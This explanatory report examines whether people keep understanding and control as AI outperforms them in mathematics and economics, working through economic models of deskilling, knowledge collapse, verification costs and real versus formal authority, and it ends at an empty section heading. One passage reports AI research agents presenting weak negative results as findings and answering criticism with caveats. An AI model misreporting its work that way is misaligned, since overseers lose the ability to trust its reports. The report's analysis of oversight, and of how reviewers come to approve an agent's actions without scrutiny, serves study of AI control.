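# Can people keep understanding and control when machines do science and economics better than they do?

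## The question and what its words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now solve some problems in science and economics better than most of the people who use them, and they have solved a few that no person had managed. One worry is that people who rely on these systems may lose understanding, meaning the ability to explain the work, build on it or catch its mistakes. Another is about control, meaning who decides what the systems are for and what happens to their answers. Control may depend on who is most capable, or on who owns the machines and writes the rules.

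A person can have either understanding or control without the other. A patient who agrees to chemotherapy may have no idea how the drug works, but she can refuse it, ask for another doctor or stop halfway. A junior analyst at a bank may know exactly why the bank is turning down a loan, and may even have built the model behind the decision, but have no say in it. So evidence that people understand less doesn't show that they control less, and a law that gives people the final say doesn't by itself help them understand more. But control requires at least enough knowledge to notice that something is going wrong. The patient's right to stop is little use to her if she can't tell that the treatment is failing. Much of the dispute is about how much knowledge is enough.

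### Understanding, verification and skill

Understanding here means being able to explain why an answer is right, use it in new cases and notice when it fails. Verification means establishing that an answer is right, which people can do without knowing why. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051 without knowing how to factor 8,051.

Mathematicians can now do the same with very long arguments. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written this kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in the others. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*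 (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof as correct and left the explanation of its ideas to later work. A person still has to understand enough to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind.

AI tools already do much of the work that economists produce, according to Irwin's *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026). Economics has no counterpart to Lean for checking that work. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a programme at the University of Zurich in which AI agents write evaluations of government policies. When the researchers ran an AI verifier over 1,000 of these papers, it flagged at least one severe error in 842. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by leading journals found a grave error in one in ten, but the two exercises used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable. The same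 article reports an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, on papers in economic theory. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but did not reliably replace the human judgement needed to find one. Forecasts are even harder to verify because people react to them. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* gives the example of a central bank that warns of inflation. The warning alone may tighten credit and so change the economy that the bank was forecasting.

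People need skill to check such work themselves, and they can lack it for two reasons. Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire it at all, because the machine did the work that would have been practice. The glossary to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a study of what medicine can learn from aviation, makes the same distinction. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 medical review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, adds mis-skilling, where the learner picks up the machine's errors as habits. Researchers can measure deskilling by comparing a doctor's test scores over time. A trainee who never had the skill has no earlier score, so researchers must find comparable trainees who learned without the machine. Not every tool takes the practice away. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making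 us dumber?*, reports studies suggesting that AI weakens learning when it replaces effort, while tools that guide people may help them keep their skills.

### Control and authority

Control means being able to set what a system is for, to refuse or reverse its decisions, and to enforce those choices. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists the standard distinction between formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

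Their model shows how a boss can keep all her rights and still lose most of the decisions. She and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would do serious damage. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by putting in more effort. If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, picking blindly is too risky, so she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if *e* is 0.9, a boss who learns what the projects are worth in half her cases leaves 45% of decisions to the subordinate. If her workload grows until she can do so in only one case in ten, the subordinate makes 81% of decisions under the same rules.

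A boss can sensibly approve a subordinate's favourite project blindly as long as such projects are, on average, good for her too. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in firms. Applying their argument to an AI subordinate requires assuming that its aims overlap with the boss's in the same way, and that she can tell whether they do.

Most rules about AI deal with formal authority. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight as a main safeguard, meaning that a person reviews a system's output and may overrule it. Whether the reviewer also has real authority depends on what she can find out in the time she has. AI agents are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly ask for permission and users stop paying close attention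 to what they approve.

This differs from automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when a person's own evidence should have led them to reject it. The uninformed boss in the model has no evidence of her own to compare with the advice. Training against bias will not help a reviewer in that position.

### Two answers to who decides

One answer is that the more capable party ends up deciding, whatever the rules. A person who cannot evaluate a proposal has no reason to give for overruling it, so she can only approve it or refuse it blindly. Refusing a better adviser loses money and sometimes lives, and it lets competitors who accept the advice get ahead. Aghion and Tirole recall that the sociologist Max Weber noticed something similar in bureaucracies, where officials own none of the means of administration but may still exert substantial control over how it runs.

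The rival answer is that ownership and law decide who has control, and capability matters little. This answer also has roots in economics, in work by Grossman, Hart and Moore on how owning an asset gives the owner the right to decide how it is used. On this view, an AI system is an asset. It holds no property, signs no contracts and cannot resign, so whatever it can do adds to its owner's power. The owner also sets its goal, data and budget before any particular decision comes up. Brilliant people often work for less brilliant owners, and a better machine would just make the owner's position more valuable. The people with most to fear would be those who own nothing and are subject to the result. Research should then focus on the power structure, meaning the ownership, law, contracts and bargaining strength that determine who may decide and who bears the consequences.

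*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, contains an anecdote that fits neither answer well. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The owners wanted the automatic system on, and had presumably installed it because it did the job better. The operators had neither the better technique nor the property rights, but they could switch to manual because they were in the control room.

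A mixed view is therefore plausible, and Aghion and Tirole's own model is one version. In it, the boss can always reverse the subordinate's decision, but she will refrain if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart. Real authority also moves downwards when the boss is overloaded, when the decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before anyone intervenes. These conditions are observable, so the disagreement is easier to resolve than it looks. Researchers can keep the machine the same and vary the owner, the rules or the time for review, which should change little if capability decides who has real authority. They can also keep the rules the same and improve the machine, which should change little if ownership decides.

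### Where machines stand in late 2026

Both answers concern a capability gap, which is how much better the machine is at a given task than the people who use or supervise it. The gap is defined for each task because it varies greatly even between tasks that sound alike.

Machines' lead over people is widest in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis on prime numbers. The lead is also clear in routine economic work when the task is well defined. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who averaged about 37%. Leading models scored at or near 100%, and Claude Opus 5 finished every attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took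 between half an hour and three hours. The exact margin deserves little weight because the study is tiny and comes from Mercor, a company that sells services to AI developers.

A broader test is the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real freelance jobs that took people 29 hours on average. By 10 November 2026 the best system completed 41.3% of them to a professional standard, up from 2.5% for the best system in October 2025, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report. The test leaves out conversations with clients and projects that run for months. Scores fall steeply when systems must first work out what matters. In GDPx, a November 2026 test that places models in simulated workplaces, the top model completed only 12% of the work and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks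 Reality Check*. The finance task involves some 2,000 files, and the model must work out which ones to read.

AI agents were also weak at open-ended research in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat on one of the questions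 with a different model produced nearly all the same failures. More capable models have come out since, so the result may not last. The reviewers could judge so confidently because they had spent months on the same questions themselves, and that reason should hold for longer.

### An old worry, and Bainbridge's version of it

The fear that tools weaken their users is far older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king tells the inventor of writing that learners will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being wise. Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a worker who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his understanding, because the work never requires it. Smith wanted publicly supported schooling as a remedy. Losing a skill matters when the tool can fail and somebody has to notice and take over. Some skills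 can be lost without much harm, such as reciting an epic from memory, which few people now need to do because they have the book.

Bainbridge wrote about that situation. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and step in when something unusual happens. But manual skill, particularly the sense of timing, decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while one who has only watched for years may make it swing around the target. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often and forget classroom teaching they don't practice. The operator takes over only when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual, and automation has removed the practice that would maintain that skill.

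She also noticed that the people supervising automated plants in her day were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. Today we would say that one generation loses its skills (deskilling) and the next never acquires them (never-skilling). *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) calls the medical counterpart "upskilling inhibition". Trainees who always get the answer from AI miss out on working through the difficult cases that teach doctors to diagnose.

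Bainbridge argued that people are also poor at monitoring. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a screen on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, although the owners installed it because it decides better or faster than the operator does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her remedies were regular hands-on control, simulator practice, and computers that decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow. Whoever runs the plant has to be willing to accept that such computers may be technically less efficient.

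Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that oversight wears down the overseer. Their paper is a position paper, and Bainbridge argues from studies of plant operators and pilots. Neither paper measures how fast a scientist or an economist loses the ability to check a machine.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. Aghion and Tirole prove that a boss can lose real authority without losing any rights, but their proof doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals or banks. The best way to establish cause and effect is an experiment that randomly gives AI to some people and not others. But most experiments are short and use small tasks, so they detect over-reliance in an afternoon more easily than the decay of a skill over ten years.

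Field data cover real professionals and students over longer periods. But people who take up AI differ from those who do not, and their work often changes at the same time. Never-skilling is especially hard to measure with field data because the comparison group of people who learned without AI shrinks every year.

Case reports show that something can happen, but not how often. A single verified proof that nobody can yet explain shows that a result can be verified before anyone understands it, but judging how typical this is would require data on the many uneventful cases that nobody wrote up. Historical comparisons, and comparisons of similar machines under different owners and laws, bear most directly on who decides, although countries and firms also differ in many other ways. Surveys record what people believe about their own reliance on AI, and people are poor judges of a skill they haven't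 tried to use lately. Figures on how much research AI now leads come from companies that sell the AI.

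## Economic models of learning and checking

Bainbridge's operators lost their skill because automation took away their practice. Since 2025, several economists have asked what happens when a whole profession loses its practice this way, and their main addition is that people learn from one another. A programmer who lets an AI fix her bugs loses some skill, and she also stops posting the solutions that other programmers used to look up. She may gladly accept her own loss because the AI's fix works, but she doesn't take into account the loss to everyone else.

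### Learning for oneself, knowledge for everyone

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model around that second loss. In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how government bonds work or what an infection does to the body, is useful to everybody in a community. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one investor's tolerance for risk or one patient's symptoms. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom still can't treat a disease she doesn't understand.

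In the model, the same effort produces both knowledge about a person's own case and general knowledge. Someone who reads about finance to choose a pension learns what she needs, and also learns things about markets that she passes on. But she considers only her own pension when deciding how hard to study. AI agents advise on the individual case by recommending a pension to her, and in the basic version of the model they add nothing to general knowledge.

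Acemoglu and colleagues model each decision as two guesses, one about a number shared by the whole community and one about a number specific to the person deciding. The person succeeds if both guesses are within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge by precision, the inverse of a guess's variance. *G*(*x*) is the chance that a guess of precision *x* is within one unit of the truth. It is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4, so early gains in precision help much more than later ones. The slope of *G*, written *g*(*x*), is the gain from one more unit of precision, and it falls about ninefold between precision 1 and precision 4.

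Write *X* for the precision of general knowledge, *e* for a person's effort and τ for the precision of the AI's advice. Suppose that a fully successful decision is worth 1, that a half-right one is worth nothing, and that the scaling constants equal one. She then stops adding effort at the point where

*G*(*X*) × *g*(1 + *e* + τ) = *e*^(α − 1)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort. The right side is its cost, and α sets how steeply that cost rises. General knowledge multiplies the benefit. If *X* is near zero, her shared guess will almost certainly be wrong, and studying her own case is pointless. Better general knowledge therefore makes her study more. Good advice makes her study less, because it makes her guess about her own case precise before she starts, so effort adds little.

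Each person in the model lives for a single period, and the next cohort inherits what the last one learned. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/*X*(t+1) = 1/(*X*(t) + λG·*E*(t)) + Σ²

A cohort starts with *X*(t) and adds λG·*E*(t), where *E* is the community's total effort and λG is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields. Then new diseases appear and banks invent new products, so old knowledge fits the world less well and the variance grows by Σ². A community that stops learning therefore loses knowledge.

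Advice that lowers effort today leaves the next cohort with a smaller stock of knowledge, *X*, which lowers their return to studying, so they study even less. Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. When the return to effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about 1/(α − 1) percent. If that figure is below four (α above 1.25), a small stock of knowledge always grows back. Above four, effort falls faster than the effort needed to maintain the stock, so a small enough stock keeps shrinking. With α at 1.2, halving a very small stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter, but cuts the effort people make to less than a fifth.

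A community whose members respond that strongly has a tipping point in its level of knowledge. Above that point knowledge recovers to a high level, and below it knowledge falls to zero. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the only stable level is zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete collapse.

### A collapse in numbers

The paper's argument is mostly in symbols. I calculated the numbers here from its equations, using values that produce a collapse: α = 1.2, Σ² = 0.5, and a community whose size times λG is 10,000. The remaining constants equal one.

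Without AI, general knowledge settles at a precision of about 1.15. People get the shared guess right 72% of the time and their own guess right 68% of the time, so about 49% of decisions succeed. An AI adviser with a precision of 3 raises the chance of getting one's own guess right to 95%, and success rises to about 68%. But the return to study falls ninefold, which, with α at 1.2, cuts effort to less than a fifty-thousandth of what it was. Almost nobody adds to general knowledge after that. The next three cohorts succeed in roughly 58%, 51% and 46% of cases, so the fourth cohort to use the AI does worse than people did without it. By the eleventh cohort, success is about 31%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

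The decline is slow and, for a long time, reversible. In this example, the tipping point without AI is at a precision of about 0.04, which the community reaches only after about fifty cohorts. If people gave up the adviser before then, they would start studying again and knowledge would recover. But they might not want to, because the advice helps each person who uses it at every stage. A cohort that gave it up would do worse immediately, and only later cohorts would benefit.

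The example also depends heavily on the chosen values. Under these values, an adviser with a precision of just 0.14 causes a complete collapse, even though it raises a person's chance of judging her own case correctly only from 68% to 71%. It seems unlikely that many real professions are so close to collapse. Setting α = 2 reverses the result, and the adviser of precision 3 then permanently raises success from about 61% to about 80%. People still study at roughly an eighth of their former level, which is enough for a community of this size. The danger returns only with much better advice. Long-run success is about 77% at a precision of 10 and about 26% at a precision of 20, when the adviser is practically never wrong about the individual case.

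So a great deal depends on α, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate in what they call a "purely theoretical" analysis. For a trap to exist, a 10% drop in the return to learning would have to cut learning by more than a third. That may be realistic for somebody who looks up how to fix a tap. It seems much less realistic for surgeons, who must complete years of training anyway, and Acemoglu and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field where a required minimum of study makes effort less elastic. As evidence that collective knowledge is already declining, they cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Those figures show that people contribute less in public, but they don't measure any loss of knowledge among programmers.

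### Making the advice worse on purpose

Since the damage comes from advice that is too good, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to it. If general knowledge has run too low, the regulator first blocks all advice until people have rebuilt the stock, then permits advice up to a permanent ceiling on accuracy. A best ceiling exists because advice helps people more than it discourages learning when it is modestly accurate, but not when it is very accurate. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this the "sweet spot" and describes both phases as necessary. In the paper, the first phase is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is still high enough.

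The proposal would give today's patients worse diagnoses for the sake of later patients. In the worked example, the first three cohorts with AI do better than they would have without it, and every later cohort does worse. Acemoglu and colleagues rank policies by average welfare over an endless future, so the outcomes of any finite number of early cohorts don't affect the ranking. With the example's values, even very faint advice lowers long-run success, so the best ceiling is practically zero, which amounts to a ban.

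Their proof compares only different amounts of noise, and a less burdensome remedy may be a rule or subsidy that keeps everybody studying as much as before AI. In the example, general knowledge would then stay the same and success would remain at 68%. The burden of the effort on each person would equal about 0.00002 of the value of a successful decision. The true burden would surely be much higher, and trainees can let an AI do their compulsory exercises too. Still, the case for capping accuracy looks weak wherever a profession can make its members learn. The MIT Stone Center makes the related point that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training.

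In the basic model, better sharing of knowledge always helps because each discovery reaches more people and gives them more reason to study. But this protection grows slowly with the size of the community. When α is 1.2, making a very large community ten times larger raises the precision of the advice it can survive by only about 0.9. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI widens sharing as it improves, and general knowledge still dwindles if sharing widens slowly enough.

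An AI that passes on people's beliefs may also distort what they learn from each other. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no robust way of weighting the training data improves learning across a broad range of settings. Systems that train on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing several such systems with one global system makes people worse informed on at least one subject.

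### Older experts and machine discoveries

Everyone in the basic model is alike, and everyone studies only to improve their own decision. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out the people who look after knowledge in real communities. She draws on anthropology, where Kristen Hawkes and others have argued that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers help provide for the young. In every population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Robbins argues that senior practitioners play a similar role in a profession. Their reward comes from apprentices, reputation and the quality of the field, and AI advice about individual cases doesn't reduce it, so they would keep adding to general knowledge after everyone else had stopped.

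As Robbins notes, this has the same effect in the equations as an extension that Acemoglu and colleagues work out. They let machines produce a steady flow of general knowledge without human effort, which they call synthetic data. This flow is added to λG·*E*(t), so knowledge can no longer fall to zero. More accurate advice still lowers the level at which knowledge settles, so Acemoglu and colleagues regard their main result as intact.

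In the worked example, even a small extra flow of general knowledge has a large effect. If older experts or machines supplied it at a tenth of people's pre-AI rate, long-run success with the adviser would be about 49%, the same as before AI. At a third of the pre-AI rate, success would be about 60%, and a community would be permanently better off with the AI even though its members had almost stopped learning.

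Machines already supply a flow of general knowledge in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues single out theorem proving as a field where AI can create real novelty, because proof assistants check the results. They wrote in February 2026, before AI helped solve hundreds of open problems that autumn. The assumption that general knowledge comes mainly from people is therefore out of date for mathematics. It remains more reasonable for economics, where checking a result is slow and economists often disagree about the outcome.

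However, a verified proof that nobody can explain is an unusual kind of general knowledge, because mathematicians can use the result in further proofs without gaining the ideas they would need for a similar problem. The model has a single quantity, *X*, for both results and ideas, so it can't represent a field in which verified results accumulate while fewer people understand them.

Robbins's reply assumes a steady supply of older experts who have built up their judgement over decades. Those experts were once beginners, so the future supply depends on what beginners do today.

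### Who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how workers pass on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words and that others acquire by working next to them. A junior investment banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model, but she learns which model to choose and which figures look wrong by watching a senior banker.

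People in this model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert combines her own judgement with a set of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks better than novices can, and novices do the rest. A novice who works for an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Because each working expert takes on more than one novice, the best experts multiply and the least skilled ones drop out. In the basic version this is the only source of growth, and in the long run output grows from one generation to the next by the factor

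1 + *g* = (*N* − *I*)^θ

where *g* now stands for the growth rate, *N* is the number of routine tasks and *I* the number that machines do. The difference, *N* − *I*, is how many novices each expert trains. The exponent θ reflects how common exceptionally skilled people are.

When machines take over more entry-level tasks, output rises at once, because the machines do those tasks better and because weaker experts can start producing with the novices top experts no longer need. But those novices then learn from weaker experts, and later they teach what they learned. The total number of entry-level jobs doesn't change in the basic model, so an economist who looked only at junior employment would miss the problem.

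The trade-off between immediate output and later growth can be large. In Ide's example, there are 2.7 routine tasks, one of them automated, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. Output grows by about 30% per generation. By my own calculation, which ignores the cost of the machines, automating a further 0.2 of a task raises output by about 22% immediately but slows growth to about 22% per generation. In the fourth generation after the change, output is about 5% lower than it would have been otherwise, and the gap keeps widening.

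Novices would pay to prevent this if they could, because a place beside a top expert is worth a great deal to them later. But they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it can't seize. They can only offer to work for little or nothing, and automation has just made their work less useful. Ide shows that total income over all generations, discounted to the present, can therefore fall even though everyone acts sensibly.

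In the same model, growth speeds up if AI also reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project, because the best experts can then run more projects and train more people. New kinds of work that need many juniors have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but the studies so far don't follow displaced juniors to their next job. There is more support for the idea that juniors learn by working near experts. Ide cites Emanuel and others (2026), who found that younger engineers at a large American company got more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat with experienced colleagues.

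Unlike Acemoglu and colleagues, Ide predicts a slow loss of quality rather than a collapse. In his model, novices can't choose to stop learning, and someone always teaches them. The result also depends on an unlimited supply of exceptional skill at the top. Without it, growth in the basic version of the model fades whatever machines do. Ide treats this supply as a stand-in for people who draw on an unlimited stock of possible ideas.

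### When checking costs more than doing

In Ide's model judgement always comes from a person. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to take over much of the judgement as well. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work that people do.) The scarce resource will then be people's capacity to check what the agents have done. Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for every task:

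Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result shows ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the available computing power halves the cost of having a machine do the work but doesn't change the cost of checking it. The cost of checking depends mostly on how long people must wait to find out whether the work was good. A programmer sees a compiler error in a moment, while a start-up investor waits years for a result. Experienced people can often foresee the result, but they also charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, her check costs 50% more.

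Firms hand a task to an agent when doing so costs less than a person's wage. They check the result when checking is worth more to them than it costs. These two comparisons divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

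A short piece of code with a good test belongs in the safe zone, while an AI-written program that would take people months to read line by line belongs in the runaway zone. Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway zone to grow because computing gets cheaper and human attention doesn't. They measure the danger by the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that agents can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably check.

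The gap between the share of tasks that agents can do and the share that people can check can be misleading. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero. But if only 40% of tasks are in both groups, people can't check a third of what the agents do. Catalini and colleagues also define this overlap, which they call the verifiable share, and it is more informative than the gap.

Part of their argument is true by definition. Once a check becomes automatic, like a test that a program either passes or fails, they count it as ordinary work that machines can do. They use "verification" only for the checking that people still have to do themselves, so it is bound to look scarce. The substantive question is how much of that checking remains, and the answer varies by field. Little remains in mathematics if people only want to know that a theorem holds, because Lean can check a formal proof automatically.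 Much more remains in economic policy, where it may take decades to find out whether a pension reform worked.

Two processes make checking harder over time, according to Catalini and colleagues. They call the first the missing junior loop. It is never-skilling on the scale of an economy: people become able to check difficult work by doing easier work first, and firms automate the easier work. In the equation for it, schooling and practice multiply each other and existing expertise fades at a constant rate:

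Change in expertise = δ × schooling^γ × practice^(1 − γ) − *d* × expertise

If practice falls to zero, so does the supply of new expertise, however long people stay at university. If γ is 0.3, for example, for a trade that people learn mostly by doing, halving the hours of practice lowers the long-run stock of expertise by about 38% (again this report's own arithmetic).

Practice in simulations also counts, in proportion to how realistic they are, so Bainbridge's simulators are part of the remedy here too. But someone has to pay for them, since a trainee in a simulator produces nothing to sell. Catalini and colleagues are fairly optimistic that AI itself will make such practice cheap and good. They cite falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI as evidence for the loop. Those figures could understate the loss if Ide is right that the quality of mentors matters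 as well, or overstate it if the lost jobs taught little.

The second process, the codifier's curse, affects people who already have the expertise. Each time an expert corrects an AI's answer, she creates an example the next version can learn from. The unusual cases that justified her fee become training data. Experts as a group might do better if they all refused this work, but any one who refuses loses the fee to a colleague who accepts.

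The curse also complicates the example of the programmer who posts her solutions. Her posts add to the general knowledge that makes other people's study worthwhile, but they also train the system that makes such study seem unnecessary. Acemoglu and colleagues take the accuracy of the advice as given, so their main model includes only the first effect.

Firms will be tempted to have one AI check another, because the cost of doing so falls with the cost of computing. Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems with the same design and training will overlook the same mistakes. Their model includes a large penalty for this, whose size they assume. In the Zurich exercise with machine-written policy papers, the AI verifier flagged severe errors in most of the papers, which suggests that the writer and the verifier don't overlook all the same mistakes. The exercise doesn't show how many errors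 both missed, because the verifier couldn't flag those.

Unchecked work that fails its purpose still uses resources and looks like output. Catalini and colleagues calculate how much of agents' work fits this description by multiplying the share that people can't check by the fraction of that share that departs from what people wanted. If people can check 60% of the work and a tenth of the rest isn't what they wanted, the result is 4% of everything the agents do. A firm may know this and go ahead anyway, because it keeps the savings and much of the eventual damage falls on others.

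## Economic and political models of who decides

A firm that doesn't check its AI agents' work usually still has the right to do so. Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate can be used to calculate how much control such a right gives in practice. Suppose the boss is informed about the projects in 60% of cases and her subordinate in 50%. He makes the real decision when he is informed and she is not, which is 20% of cases (0.4 × 0.5). Now suppose a machine that is informed in 95% of cases replaces him. The boss has far more proposals to read, and checking them takes effort, so she is informed in only 10%. The machine then makes 85.5% of the decisions (0.9 × 0.95), although her legal rights have not changed.

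### What the right to overrule is worth

The boss may be perfectly content with this. It depends on how far the two parties' interests agree, which Aghion and Tirole measure with a number, α, between zero and one. If the boss's favourite project would earn her 100, the subordinate's favourite earns her 100 × α on average. Her expected profit, as a share of the most she could earn and before the cost of her own effort, is

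*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α

where *E* and *e* are again the chances that she and the subordinate are informed. To see what the right to overrule adds, compare her with a boss who has given the decision away for good, so that an informed subordinate picks his own favourite even when she knows better. If both parties put in the same effort as before, the right is worth

*E* × *e* × (1 − α)

because it makes a difference only when both of them are informed and they want different things.

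| | Boss informed in 60% of cases, subordinate in 50% | Boss informed in 10% of cases, machine in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the boss leaves to the other party | 20% | 85.5% |
| Boss's profit if α is 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Boss's profit if α is 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Value of the right to overrule if α is 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Value of the right to overrule if α is 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

When the boss's and the machine's interests mostly agree, she does slightly better with the machine, because one of them nearly always knows which project is good. When their interests mostly differ, she loses almost half her profit by using it. Her right to overrule it also falls to about a third of its former value, because she rarely knows when to use that right. The right therefore protects her least against a subordinate who knows much more than she does, which is the core of the case that capability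 determines who decides.

But if the machine's proposals would lose the boss money on average, she should refuse every one she can't judge, and the machine would have no real authority however capable it was. Suppose an average proposal would cost her a fifth of what her own favourite would earn. Refusing blindly would save her 0.855 × 0.2, or about 17% of her best possible profit. An uninformed boss can therefore gain a lot from the right to refuse proposals, but little from the right to replace the machine's choice with her own. She has to know that the proposals lose money on average, but she may be able to learn that from past results without understanding any single proposal.

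The boss can also ask for evidence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where the subordinate might propose a project that harms the boss, but can also prove what a project is worth. The uninformed boss can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A mathematician uses her authority in this way when she accepts a machine's theorem only with a Lean proof, but a finance minister has no comparable proof to ask for when a machine forecasts growth.

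Many AI agents act first and face review afterwards. Aghion and Tirole model a version of this in which the subordinate needs no prior approval, but the boss can stop a running project at a cost. Their political example is a president, whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. If stopping a project costs $10,000, the boss lets every mistake that would cost less than that stand, even when she knows about it. Better information won't help her with these smaller mistakes, but making them cheaper to undo will.

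A subordinate who knows something that would make his boss's own research easier may also prefer not to tell her. In the model, a subordinate who is informed in 95% of cases gains from telling her only if her favourite project would give him at least 95% of what his own favourite would. An independent contractor whom she can't overrule always gains from telling her. Applying this to an AI system assumes that the system has aims of its own, which it may not, though the company that built it does.

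### When a less accurate machine pays

A well-informed boss can also discourage her subordinate from working hard, because he has little reason to study the projects if she will probably overrule him. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses this effect in a model where the AI works for the boss and the subordinate is a person. One example is a lorry driver who shares the cab with a self-driving system. With probability *E*, the AI learns without effort what the projects are worth, and it always picks the boss's favourite. The driver has to make an effort to learn anything, and his preferences may differ from the boss's. He may want a route through a friend's town at lunchtime, for example.

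In their worked example the AI has the final say, and the person's chance of being informed is 1 − *E*. He relaxes as the machine improves. The boss earns

*E* + (1 − *E*)² × α

With α at 0.8, she earns 0.80 without any AI and 0.70 with one that is informed half the time. She earns 0.80 again only if the AI is informed three-quarters of the time. Any weaker AI makes her worse off, even if it costs nothing to run. Athey and colleagues show that a firm may therefore choose an AI worse than the best available, which they call "unreliable AI". They also describe an "antagonistic AI", used when the person has the final say. The firm biases this AI towards choices he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid having to rely on it.

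Acemoglu and colleagues needed a regulator to blur the advice because the people who used it ignored the harm to later generations. In this model, by contrast, the firm itself loses when its staff stop trying, so it has its own reason to choose a weaker machine. However, the worked example assumes that a person without AI would always find the answer. If they would find it only half the time, the same equations make every improvement in the AI profitable. With the AI in charge, a weaker machine can be more profitable only if the unaided person's chance of finding the answer, multiplied by α, is more than one half. Firms' incentive to protect human effort therefore exists mainly in work that people already do well, and it disappears where the machine's lead is greatest. The model also deals with effort rather than skill. It assumes that the driver who stops paying attention when the system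 improves could start again the next day.

### What an owner can do

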